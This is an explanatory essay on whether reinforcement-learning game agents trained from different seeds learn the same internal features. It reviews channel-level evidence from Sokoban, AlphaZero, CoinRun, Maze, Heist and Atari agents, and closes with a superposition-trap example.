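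The program tried different spatial offsets and both signs for every channel. It needed to try offsets because many maps in the hand-analysed network are shifted by one square relative to the level, and one is shifted by two squares in one direction. It needed to try both signs because the sign is close to arbitrary in this architecture, unlike in a ReLU network. Flipping the sign of tanh's input flips the sign of its output, so a channel can hold the same route as negative numbers, and the next layer can compensate with reversed weights. (One pooling step that takes a maximum is an exception.) For example, one of the main "box down" channels in the hand-analysed network is negative wherever a box will move down.

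| Network | For boxes | For the agent | All planning channels | Short-term | Long-term | Next action, at the agent's square | Next action, on all squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (also analysed by hand) | 31 | 7 | 38 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 21 | 7 | 28 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 36 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 27 | 8 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 27 | 6 | 33 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 26.8 | 7.2 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

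Each network has between 28 and 38 planning channels out of 96, and at least three quarters of them track boxes. When the researchers averaged the filters that connect the box channels, the extension pattern appeared in each network they show. The weights are high along the direction of travel, both forwards and backwards, and near zero elsewhere. The researchers also found the inhibition between directions again, and concluded that path channels and extension kernels are "a stable solution for DRC(3, 3)".

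The filters are better evidence than the counts. The labelling program selected channels using only activations and future moves, not the weights, so the selection did not guarantee that the filters between those channels would push activation along a route. The result also fits the view's explanation that a network has few other ways to draw a route on a map if it can move information only one square per convolution, in a game where boxes move one square per push.

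### How far the comparison goes

Taufeeque and colleagues found that each network has a similar number of channels that predict moves, and that these channels have similar connections on average. They did not pair the channels of one network with those of another, so the data in the table don't show whether a particular short-term "box right" channel in network 1 has an exact partner in network 3.

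The researchers tested the program's accuracy against their own labels for the first network, and it reached an F1 of 73.7% for box and agent channels. F1 combines the share of the program's labels that are correct with the share of the true channels that it finds. If the program and the researchers had each labeled 38 channels, for instance, this score would mean that 28 of them were the same.

The first row of the table needs care for the same reason. Like the other four, it probably comes from the program, although the paper marks it "Manual". The hand labels cover 20 box channels and 10 agent channels, and eight of these 30 are long-term, whereas the row lists 31 box, 7 agent and 5 long-term channels. The row does match the reported results for the next-action channels, where the program found three of the four at the agent's square and all four of the others. If all five rows come from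 the program, they are comparable with one another, but the number of box channels may be about 50% too high in each.

A likely cause is that a channel in Sokoban can reach an AUC of 0.95 without being specific to one direction. In the invented coin example, a channel that responded equally to coins and buzzsaws had an AUC of only 0.88, because half of the frames contained a buzzsaw. Pushes are much rarer. For example, a channel might be equally active wherever a box will move left or up, with upward pushes ahead on 5% of the squares that have no leftward push. If all the squares without a leftward push count as negative cases, the channel ranks the leftward pushes above 95% of them and ties with the other 5%, so its AUC is 0.975. It would pass as a "box left" channel although it mixes two directions. The hand analysis found 29 channels that combine directions, and the program may have counted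 some of them as box channels. Its labels therefore can't show whether a direction that has its own channel in one run is mixed with another direction in the next.

Network 2 fits the common pattern least well. It has only two long-term channels, so at least two of the four directions have none. On a level where two boxes cross the same square at different times, the network would lack the mechanism described above for some directions. Either this run solved the problem differently or the program excluded channels that just missed the threshold. The second explanation is plausible because the program seems to have found five long-term channels in network 1, where the researchers found eight.

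The evidence from the filters also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the text that "most networks" show the inhibition pattern, but in the figure caption they write that all do. Their figures show four networks, while the table has five. Averaging also hides much of the variation between filters. Even in the hand-analysed network, most individual filters between "box down" channels don't have the ideal shape, and many are shifted or include an extra square or two. Two networks could have nearly identical averages even if their individual channels have different roles.

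Finally, the program could find only the kinds of features that the researchers had already found in network 1. If network 4 had developed an additional kind, this method would have missed it. In every network, more than half of the 96 channels have no label in the table. Five networks are also a small sample for estimating how reliably runs agree. They provide only two pairs with no network in common, and a claim of 90% agreement would require 29.

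Matching channels directly would fill part of the gap, but the levels would have to be chosen carefully. A path channel marks what its own agent is going to do, so if two agents with identical mechanisms prefer different routes, their channels will disagree on the same frames, and matching will understate how similar the agents are. Levels with only one solution would avoid most of this problem.

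### A separately trained agent of the same design

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already examined a DRC(3,3) agent of their own in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as the other agent received. Its input was a symbolic description of the 8 by 8 playing area, with seven numbers per square, instead of an image.

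Bush and colleagues tested for two concepts on every square: the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Each concept has five values, the four directions and "never". Their linear probes took the 32 memory values at a single square as input and performed far better than probes given the original description of the level, so the network had computed something that its input doesn't directly provide. Extending the probes to the surrounding 3 by 3 block of squares hardly helped, which indicates that information about a square is stored at that square.

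They then used the probes' weights to change the plan. In 200 specially built levels, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and it normally took the short one. They added the "never" pattern to the squares of the short path and a direction pattern to the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For changes to a box's route, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. The rate for boxes was lower in earlier layers, down to 56.2% in the first.

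The five seeds in these experiments are for the probes, not the agent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, in a residual network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. Those agents differ in architecture or game, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

Comparing the two groups' DRC(3,3) agents is more useful. They differ in seed, input format and length of training, yet both store, square by square, where boxes will go. Both also appear to build routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. This structure appeared early in both agents. The probes of Bush and colleagues worked well within the first 50 million steps, and the mutual inhibition in the other agent was in place after 19 million. The concept of a planned push therefore seems to return in this architecture.

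How the plan is spread over the channels is less certain, because a linear probe works equally well whether a concept has moved to another channel, been split across several or been mixed with other concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues object that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In their own agent, editing the channels directly changed the next move more often than editing along a probe's direction. The rates were 86.3% and 82.5% for boxes, and 53.2% and 20.7% for the agent's steps. This shows that the plan lines up with single channels in their network, but probe scores are not enough to establish the same for the other group's agent.

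### AlphaZero across training runs

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes the board as a stack of 8 by 8 maps and processes it in 20 residual blocks with 256 channels each. Unlike the other agents here, it chooses moves with the help of a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared several of its training runs.

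They trained linear probes for many chess concepts, from whether a player can capture the opponent's queen to the overall score the chess engine Stockfish 8 gives a position. Each probe received all 16,384 activations of a block, with a penalty that kept most of its weights at zero. They repeated this for every block and at many stages of training, then charted where in the network each concept could be read and from what point in training. The test positions came from human games, so they did not depend on either run's own play.

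A second run from another seed produced matching charts. In both runs, many concepts became readable at about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues describe "remarkable consistency", but they compare the charts without measuring how closely they agree. Some agreement was bound to occur, because a probe can read simple concepts, such as the number of pieces, from the input. Agreement on complex concepts such as the Stockfish score is more informative, because probes could barely predict that score early in training but later explained more than 75% of its variance from the tenth block onwards.

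These probes show that the second run also had the concepts of the first, but again they do not show how the concepts were spread over the channels. The penalty does give a hint, because a small fraction of a block's activations was enough for good predictions. The researchers take this as a sign that channels specialise, but they did not check whether the channels selected in one run had counterparts in the other.

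The runs did differ in one of their preferred moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black usually moves a knight to f6 or a pawn to a6 on the third move. Two of four runs gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move 85% to 90%. McGrath and colleagues are not surprised, because chess theorists consider the two moves about equally good.

This result limits the view that a game favours one solution. When two options are equally good, training can settle firmly on either. Sokoban has such ties too. In the hand-analysed network, the weights behind the mutual inhibition are slightly uneven, so the network chooses "down" over "right" when two routes are equally good. Another seed could favour "right" and still have the same path channels and extension kernels.

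## The view that concepts return divided among channels or mixed with others

On a second view, different runs learn the same information but arrange it differently across their channels. Two CoinRun agents both need the locations of coins, enemies and walls, so both learn to represent them. But a coin signal that has its own channel in run A might be divided among four channels in run B, one of which might also respond to buzzsaws. Comparing the runs channel by channel would then make them look more different than they are. Linear probes found the same planned pushes in two Sokoban agents and the same chess concepts in two runs of AlphaZero, but the probes couldn't show how each network distributed those concepts across its channels.

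The second view is that the way a concept is spread across channels depends on the seed, which would make a single channel the wrong unit for comparing runs. The first view also allows a concept to occupy several channels, as in Sokoban, but implies that every run spreads it in much the same way.

### Why training may leave the arrangement open

Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's channels, and many different sets of weights can give the same sum. For example, suppose the critic's estimate of success should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, with its coin and the long wall beside it. The network can add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The two appear together in ordinary levels, so both versions are about equally accurate and training does little to favor either. The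 researchers who trained the best-documented CoinRun agent used this example to explain the odd finding that a buzzsaw-detecting channel sometimes raised their network's estimate of success.

When several channels carry one concept together, the split can differ between runs. One run could put most of a coin signal in a single channel, and another could divide it evenly. Concepts can also mix when a game has more useful patterns than a layer has channels. Some patterns must then share channels, and the initial weights may influence which ones do.

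A similar pattern appears in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. According to studies that Shi and colleagues review, only some features have one-to-one matches across SAEs trained from different seeds. The features that rarely have matches are concentrated in small subspaces that do recur. In the coin and buzzsaw example, this would mean that the plane containing both signals is the same in two runs, but the axes within it differ. Shi and colleagues expect the initial weights and the regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) to strongly affect whether single directions match, and to have less effect on whether subspaces do. However, the seeds in these studies are those of the SAEs, and the work is mainly on language models, so it can't establish what happens when someone trains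 a game agent twice.

### A CoinRun agent with almost one feature per channel

Much of the evidence on single channels in CoinRun comes from one network with five convolutional layers. Researchers trained it for about two billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. They focused on the third layer, which has 32 channels, because readable features were much harder to find in the other layers.

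To find concepts, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They recorded a few thousand frames and put the activations in a table A, with one row for every position in every frame and one column for every channel. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

A ≈ W H, with no negative numbers in W or H.

Each row of H is a direction, a list of 32 weights that specifies how much each channel contributes. Each column of W shows how strongly one direction is active at every position. Most directions had nearly all their weight on one channel, although NMF could have spread it over many. The same happened when the researchers applied NMF to attributions, which measure how much each activation raises or lowers the critic's estimate. In one frame they chose as an example, the ten most important combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the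 total attribution.

This favours the single channel as a unit, but NMF only adds channels together, so it would have no direction for a coin if the network represented it as the activation of one channel minus that of another.

Sixteen of the directions have hand-written labels. According to these, two directions detect the left end of a platform and two detect the right end. One responds to buzzsaws and another to "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Four of the 16 labels contain an "or". Since each direction is close to a single channel, the repeated labels suggest that some concepts are divided among channels, and the labels with "or" suggest that some channels mix concepts. Some labels with "or" may not indicate mixing, though. For example, "agent or enemy moving right" could be a single visual pattern that fits two kinds of character.

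The coin direction is a clearer case of mixing. In this version of the game, two small squares in the top left corner of the frame show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. For each position on the screen, the researchers found the frame that activated the coin direction most strongly there. These frames showed coins on the right of the screen and a white square in the top left corner, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed.

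The channel can represent both speed and coins with little interference because coins never appear in the left half of the frame. The dense layers have separate weights for each position, so they could use activity in the corner to measure speed and activity on the right to detect a coin. Another run could pair the coin with a different feature with as little interference, or give the coin its own channel.

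Such sharing can badly distort a comparison between runs. Suppose run A has a channel that responds only to the coin, and run B has one that responds to both the coin and the white speed square. Each object activates a single cell at full strength, and the square appears in four times as many frames as the coin. Over all positions, the two channels correlate at only √(1/5), or about 0.45, even though they match perfectly wherever a coin can appear. The correlation over the right half of the frame alone would be 1.

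### A buzzsaw edit that only partly worked

The researchers also tested whether the agent depended on the features they had found. For a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Because v was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed:

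| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction hardly affected the other kinds of failure, so the edit was precise, but it was incomplete. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures caused by making them invisible. The researchers repeated the procedure to remove more of the signal, but could not get beyond about 50% without damaging other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

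The experiment doesn't show where those other detectors are. They could be other directions in the same layer that respond to buzzsaws or platforms, or signals too weak to have been labeled. If a second run had the same detectors but a different one was strongest, a researcher who compared only the strongest channels would wrongly conclude that the buzzsaw concept had changed.

Whether a concept has its own channel can depend on the network's architecture. The researchers began with a deeper network and made several changes to make it easier to interpret. Reducing the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to matter most. In the deeper network, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable ones, while in the shallow network they were concentrated in the third layer. Finding a concept almost entirely in one channel of a network designed for readability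 is therefore weak evidence about deeper agents.

### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

In Procgen's standard Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent with 15 convolutional layers that other researchers had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

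A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a map of 16 by 16 cells. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, the clearest example, values are positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese.

The researchers checked whether the agent uses these channels for the cheese's location by replacing the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. The researchers looked at decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 11% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in the same place and in 40% when it had the cheese elsewhere.

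A second version of the test covered every free square in 30 mazes and included 11 randomly chosen other channels as a control. The figures are average changes in the action probabilities:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made little difference for the other channels, so the information seems concentrated in the chosen 11. But about 70% of the effect of replacing the cheese channels remained when the cheese hadn't moved, so they apparently also carry something else that the agent uses, such as information about walls. In the group's earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), Turner considered these numbers weaker than he would expect if the channels depended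 only on the cheese. The researchers suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on the agent's actions, which would raise both figures in the first row.

The cheese concept is divided among 11 channels, some of which duplicate each other while others contribute something of their own. When Turner and colleagues set a single cell of channel 55 or 88 to a high positive value, the effects were similar, and the mouse was attracted to the corresponding place in the maze. Channel 42 behaved very differently and influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Setting all of channel 55 to zero reliably weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese, but only slightly.

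Mini and colleagues measured how much the additional channels help. They removed the cheese from the maze, edited the activations to attract the mouse to a chosen square, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading there. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for an edit to channel 55 alone and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. These are probabilities per step, so the difference compounds over a path. At a constant 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without deviating 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

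Editing the whole layer also worked better than removing channel 55. The researchers recorded all 32,768 activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the layer's activations as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. The same vector worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The useful unit here was a pattern across many channels and positions.

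### Channels that point in two directions

Another researcher looked at the last convolutional layer of the same Maze network, where many channels indicate which way to go. Of the ten channels that differed most in an initial test, two indicated "up", one "right", two "left" and two "down". The other three each indicated a pair of directions, such as "down or left". The researcher checked only two of these labels, channel 121 ("up") and channel 73 ("right"), on a larger set of random mazes.

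Channel 73 is also an example of how mixing can go unnoticed on ordinary levels. When the cheese was in the top right region, as in training, strong activity in this channel nearly always meant that the path to the cheese led right. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was strongly active, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but the cheese lay in that direction in only about a third of them. In the rest, the channel indicated the way to the corner. Someone using training mazes to compare two runs would label the channel "right, towards the cheese" in both, even if only one run also used it for the corner.

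The channels affect behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is usually a mistake, setting channel 121 to zero increased how often the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. Setting 16 of the most important channels to zero in a test maze changed the policy a great deal, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese. The direction of travel, like the buzzsaw signal in CoinRun, didn't depend on any small group of channels.

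### Four objects in the same Heist channels

The strongest evidence for mixing comes from Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained one five-layer agent, modelled on the CoinRun network, for about 800 million steps. They built a T-shaped maze and recorded one walk through it. At each step they made four versions of the frame that differed only in the object at the end of the arm, and measured the average activation of each channel.

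They did not find one channel for each object. The same channels were active for all four, at different levels. Over the course of the walk, the four curves for a channel rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer examined and 0.931 in the next. (The layers are named 3a and 4a, and are the fourth and fifth in the network.)

The correlations are weaker evidence for sharing than they appear, because the four versions of each frame were almost identical. A channel that responded only to walls would also have produced correlations of 1. The steady distance between the curves is better evidence, because it means the level of one channel could distinguish the four objects.

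Changing the activation levels changed the agent's target. In a maze with one object in each of four arms and no locks, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials without intervention. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went to the green key first in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key first in 52%. Such large shifts push the network outside its normal range, so they may not redirect the agent in the same way that it normally chooses a target.

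A less disruptive experiment supports this view more strongly. The researchers noticed that activations were strongly negative in parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected the objects there. When they set the activations to zero in three of the maze's four arms, the agent always went into the fourth, although the others were not blocked. It avoided the edited arms whichever object they contained. They then removed channels from the edit one by one until they reached the smallest set that still always worked, which had 13 of the layer's 32 channels. Leaving out just one of these could lower the success rate by as much as 25%.

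The signal that marks places still to visit needs 13 channels in this network, but another run might need a different number. Even in this network, removing the channels in a different order might have led to a different set. The result does show that the signal is spread over several channels, so a researcher would not find it by looking for a single one.

The same agent has specialised channels in its first convolutional layer, where five channels detect the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five detect the red key and three detect the gem. The concepts become mixed in later layers. Two runs could therefore agree well on single channels near the input and poorly in later layers, so a score for one layer can't represent the whole network.

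The researchers also trained five SAEs on each of two later layers, expecting them to separate the four objects. The SAEs preserved the agent's performance almost completely, but individual features still redirected the agent towards several different objects. This suggests that the sharing isn't just due to looking at channels instead of other directions, though most of the successful edits needed activation values far above the normal range.

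The researchers saved 60 checkpoints during training and confirmed that the negative regions were present across them, but the details of individual channels drifted by an amount they do not report. If channels change roles within a single run while the overall mechanism stays the same, we should expect two runs to disagree somewhat even if the seed has no lasting effect. A study of seeds would need to measure how much one run's channels change between late checkpoints and use that as a baseline.

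### Three agents that differ in more than their seeds

It is tempting to treat the Maze and Heist agents as two outcomes of the same process, one with dedicated cheese channels and the other with channels shared among objects. The two differ in almost every respect, however:

| | CoinRun agent | Maze agent | Heist agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 5 | 15, with residual connections | 5 |
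| Training steps | about 2 billion | 200 million | about 800 million |
| Training levels | newly generated | 100,000 | newly generated |
| Objects to collect | a coin | cheese | up to three keys and a gem |
| Main finding | mostly near-single channels, some with second roles | 11 of 128 channels track the cheese | the same channels distinguish four objects by level |

The Heist researchers suggest that having several goals in sequence leads a network to reuse channels. This is plausible, since a network that pursues one object at a time can use the same channels to reach each of them. But Maze has only one object to collect, so an agent trained on it could not have shown this reuse.

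CoinRun and Heist are a closer pair, because the two agents have similar architectures. They still look very different, which suggests that a five-layer design doesn't guarantee that each feature will sit in nearly one channel. But the game, the training and the method of analysis also differed, along with the seed. The CoinRun researchers used NMF to find directions that are active in particular places, while the Heist researchers compared averages over whole maps. The two networks might have looked more alike if each group had used the other's method.

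### The missing comparison between seeds

Testing this view requires several agents that differ only in their seed. A limited search of papers and forum posts found no study that matches channels between such agents for CoinRun, another Procgen game or Atari, and so no documented case of a named concept moving to another channel or merging with a different concept between seeds. The CoinRun researchers trained pairs of networks for a separate experiment, but they rated how interpretable each network's features were and did not match features between the networks.

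In a comment on the Maze team's work, one member wrote that Mini had retrained networks with the same architecture and found that they behaved similarly. The member gave no figures for this result and did not say which channels the retrained networks used. The same person expected activation edits to have a good chance of working in other agents too, through differently numbered channels. This prediction, if correct, would support the first view.

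The agent with the 11 cheese channels is one of 15 networks, each trained with the cheese in a region of a different size, from a single corner square to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues examined the behaviour of most of the others and reported that subtracting a cheese vector had broadly similar effects in nearly all of them. Even setting aside the difference in training, this test can't separate the two views, because a cheese vector covers a whole layer and the researchers computed a new one for each network. It would work whether the cheese had its own channels or shared them.

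Atari agents that would allow a proper comparison have been available since 2018. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released agents for 55 games, with at least three runs from different initial weights for each algorithm they trained. All the agents have the same three convolutional layers. Such and colleagues compared what different runs do using the game's memory, 1,024 bits that mean the same thing for every agent, because each run "learns its own distinct representation" in its hidden layers. They did not try to match those layers across runs.

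The researchers did find a possible case of a concept that had its own unit in some agents but not in others. In Seaquest, a submarine game, an agent trained with Ape-X, which estimates the value of each action, had a unit in the third convolutional layer that detected submarines. They found no such unit in agents trained with two evolutionary methods, which alter the weights at random and keep what works, and activity in those agents seemed more widely distributed. So the same architecture and game can lead to either arrangement. The cause is probably the algorithm, or that the agents played differently and so met different situations. The researchers also compared the agents by eye, so they could have missed a submarine signal spread over several channels.

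The recordings in the collection come from each agent's own play, so comparing seeds would first require running the agents on a common set of frames. The comparison could reveal examples of relocated or mixed concepts, but three runs per game would provide little evidence of how often they occur in any one game.

### Whether every run could mix in the same way

Supporters of the first view can accept all these findings about single networks. If the coin channel also encodes speed in one run, it may do so in every run. In the example with a coin signal c and a buzzsaw signal b, if two runs both learn (c+b)/√2 and (c−b)/√2, their matched channels have a correlation of 1. This possibility matters in Sokoban, where many path channels in the hand-analysed network combine directions, yet the general structure of the plan seems to recur in other runs.

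*Interpretability in Action* (2024), an analysis of the Minecraft agent VPT, compares its work to a behavioural biology laboratory "with a single rat" and questions whether its results would hold even for another checkpoint of the same agent. It also cites earlier research in which the seed strongly influenced how models learned to solve a task. The same caution applies to the CoinRun, Maze and Heist findings about channels, because each rests mainly on one network.

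Given this reply, the first view also needs an explanation of why different runs would arrive at the same mixtures. Suppose a layer has to fit 16 concepts into eight channels, paired at random. The probability that the coin has the same partner in two runs is 1 in 15. If only three concepts can share its channel without interference, and all three are equally likely, the probability rises to 1 in 3. For the first view to hold, the game or the architecture would have to narrow the options much further. The fixed geometry of pushes might do that in Sokoban, but in CoinRun many things never appear in the same part of the screen as a coin, so the coin may have several good partners.

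A score from research on language models could test the two views. As Shi and colleagues describe it, researchers studying GPT-2 found the highest correlation between a neuron in one run and any neuron in a run from another seed. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating the second run's neurons, which removes any special role for single neurons, as in the test by Bau and colleagues. Finally, they averaged the difference over four other seeds.

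In a game agent with 32 uncorrelated channels of equal variance, one of the rotated channels would still correlate with a given coin channel at about 0.4 in absolute value. A relocated coin channel would therefore score about 0.6. A channel shared equally between the coin and one other concept would score about 0.3, and a coin signal spread over the layer without any preferred channel would score about zero. If the score were low but regression recovered the coin signal almost perfectly from the second run, the concept would have returned in a different arrangement. If regression also failed, no weighted sum of the second run's channels would reproduce the coin signal, and neither view would describe the result.

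## The view that each run learns features of its own

If each run learns features of its own, regression from one run to another should often fail, because the second run lacks the feature or represents it in a form that linear methods can't read. There are two independent arguments for this view.

One is that many different sets of features earn the same reward, as with the coin and the wall beside it in CoinRun.

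The other argument starts from the cascading effect, in which an agent's early actions change the frames it trains on. Suppose one run happens to practise mostly on gaps and another mostly on saws. Each gets better at what it has practised, so its usual route yields more reward than the alternative, and it takes that route more often.

When models perform equally well but rely on different features, researchers call it the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports it for neural networks that make predictions from fixed data. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extends the idea to agents. It defines the effect as several policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in how much each input contributes to a decision,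 and it reports experiments in which such policies exist. However, two networks can give an input different importance even if both detect it equally well, so a difference in importance doesn't yet show that they have different features.

### A hundred agents and two unfamiliar objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 Maze agents, far more than in any study of hidden channels described so far. They started from an odd result by other researchers, who had trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem, suggesting that it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

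The original test was flawed because shrinking the image to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent receives made the line disappear about half of the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with pure colours and no dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made a hundred runs practical.

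Each of the 100 agents trained for 10 million steps, then played the same 1,000 new levels. The researchers recorded how many steps it took to reach an object (about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one) and which object it reached first. Even an agent that pursues only one object steps on the other by accident in about 20% of levels, so they counted reaching the same object first in 80% of levels as a full preference.

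Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference, although they moved just as efficiently. With a green line in place of the red one, the same agents split between line and gem. A blue line made some agents navigate badly.

The researchers suspected that the background textures caused the difference between red and green, because the textures' colours are spread unevenly across the three colour channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

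On a black background, a yellow line looks identical in the red and green colour channels and is invisible in the blue one. An agent that detects the line only through green can't see a red line, but a green line looks to it exactly like the goal it trained on. It should therefore choose both the green line and the yellow gem, which also contains green, over the red line. Across the 100 agents, the two choices did go together, but a regression gave an R² of only 0.56, so reliance on one colour channel accounts for a little over half of the variation in the choice between gem and red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

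Another 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red colour channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split roughly evenly. In the red channel, the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal, so the agents that went to the gem were probably reacting to the green in the line, which had never been part of their goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected the agents to agree and have no explanation for the split. The result suggests that the seed affects more than the choice between two equally good colour channels.

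The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, looking for rare outcomes. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. Another did worse than random when each of the two lines had only a single colour component. The researchers were bound to find some oddities by searching such a large table of results, but each test used 1,000 levels, so sampling error is under two percentage points, too small to produce a strong preference. A comparison of five networks, like the one in Sokoban, would have about a 1% chance of including a type of agent that occurs once in 512 runs.

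### The same detectors with different weights

These experiments measure how the agents behave towards objects they never met in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not examine any hidden channels, so their results are only indirect evidence about features, and anyone who thinks that concepts return in other channels has a simple reply.

Suppose that every run develops one hidden channel, r, for the red component of an object and another, g, for the green component. The network then rates each object as

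w_r · r + w_g · g

and the agent goes to the object with the higher rating. A yellow line has r = g = 1, so in training only the sum of the two weights matters. Run A might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and run B 0.2 and 0.8. Both rate the yellow line at 1. Run A rates a red line at 0.8 and a green line at 0.2, while run B does the opposite, so the two agents go to different lines. Yet their hidden channels match perfectly, and only the weights after them differ.

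One could test this reply by inspecting the weights of an agent's first-layer filters, which would show directly whether the agent takes in green at all. A linear probe on the last hidden layer could test whether an agent that ignores green lines still represents them. If the probe does better than one on an untrained network, the feature is present and the agent doesn't use it.

The seed also set the training mazes, so part of the spread may depend on how varied those were.

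### Two features that share a direction

Changing the output weights can't help if an earlier layer has already merged two features into one signal. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an agent's own choices could cause such a merger and then keep it in place:

1. A layer with fewer dimensions than useful features has to let some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition.
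2. Overlap does little harm if the two features are rarely active at the same time. Training therefore merges features that the agent's present policy seldom brings together.
3. Some other action would bring them together. When the agent tries it, it confuses the two features and earns little.
4. The agent learns to avoid that action. Frames with both features remain rare, so training has almost no reason to separate them.

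The simplest example in the paper has two dimensions and three numbered features, called enemy, saw and coin here. Each feature has an independent random value with mean zero and variance one. The agent first chooses a low road or a high road and then meets two features. On the low road, it meets coin and either enemy or saw, with equal probability. On the high road, it meets enemy and either coin or saw. It must then report the values of the two features it met. Its reward is a bonus for the road (0 for the low road, 0.5 for the high road) minus the squared errors of its two reports.

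The network stores each feature along a direction in a plane, a vector v of length one, and reads the feature back along the same direction. If features i and j are active with values Z_i and Z_j, its report for feature i is

v_i · (v_i Z_i + v_j Z_j) = Z_i + c Z_j, where c = v_i · v_j

The error is c Z_j, and the sum of the two squared errors averages 2c². This sum is zero if the directions are perpendicular and averages 2 if they coincide. A plane contains at most two mutually perpendicular directions, so if three features share a plane, at least two of them must interfere.

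An agent that always takes the low road never meets an enemy and a saw together. The best arrangement for it is to store both along one direction and the coin along the other, and then it makes no errors. On the high road, this arrangement fails whenever an enemy and a saw appear together, because the network has stored only their sum. The squared errors average 2 in that half of the cases and 0 in the other half, or 1 overall, so the return is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An agent that always takes the high road merges saw and coin instead:

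| Features fitted to | Merged pair | Return on the low road | Return on the high road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low road only | enemy and saw | 0 | −0.5 |
| High road only | saw and coin | −1 | 0.5 |

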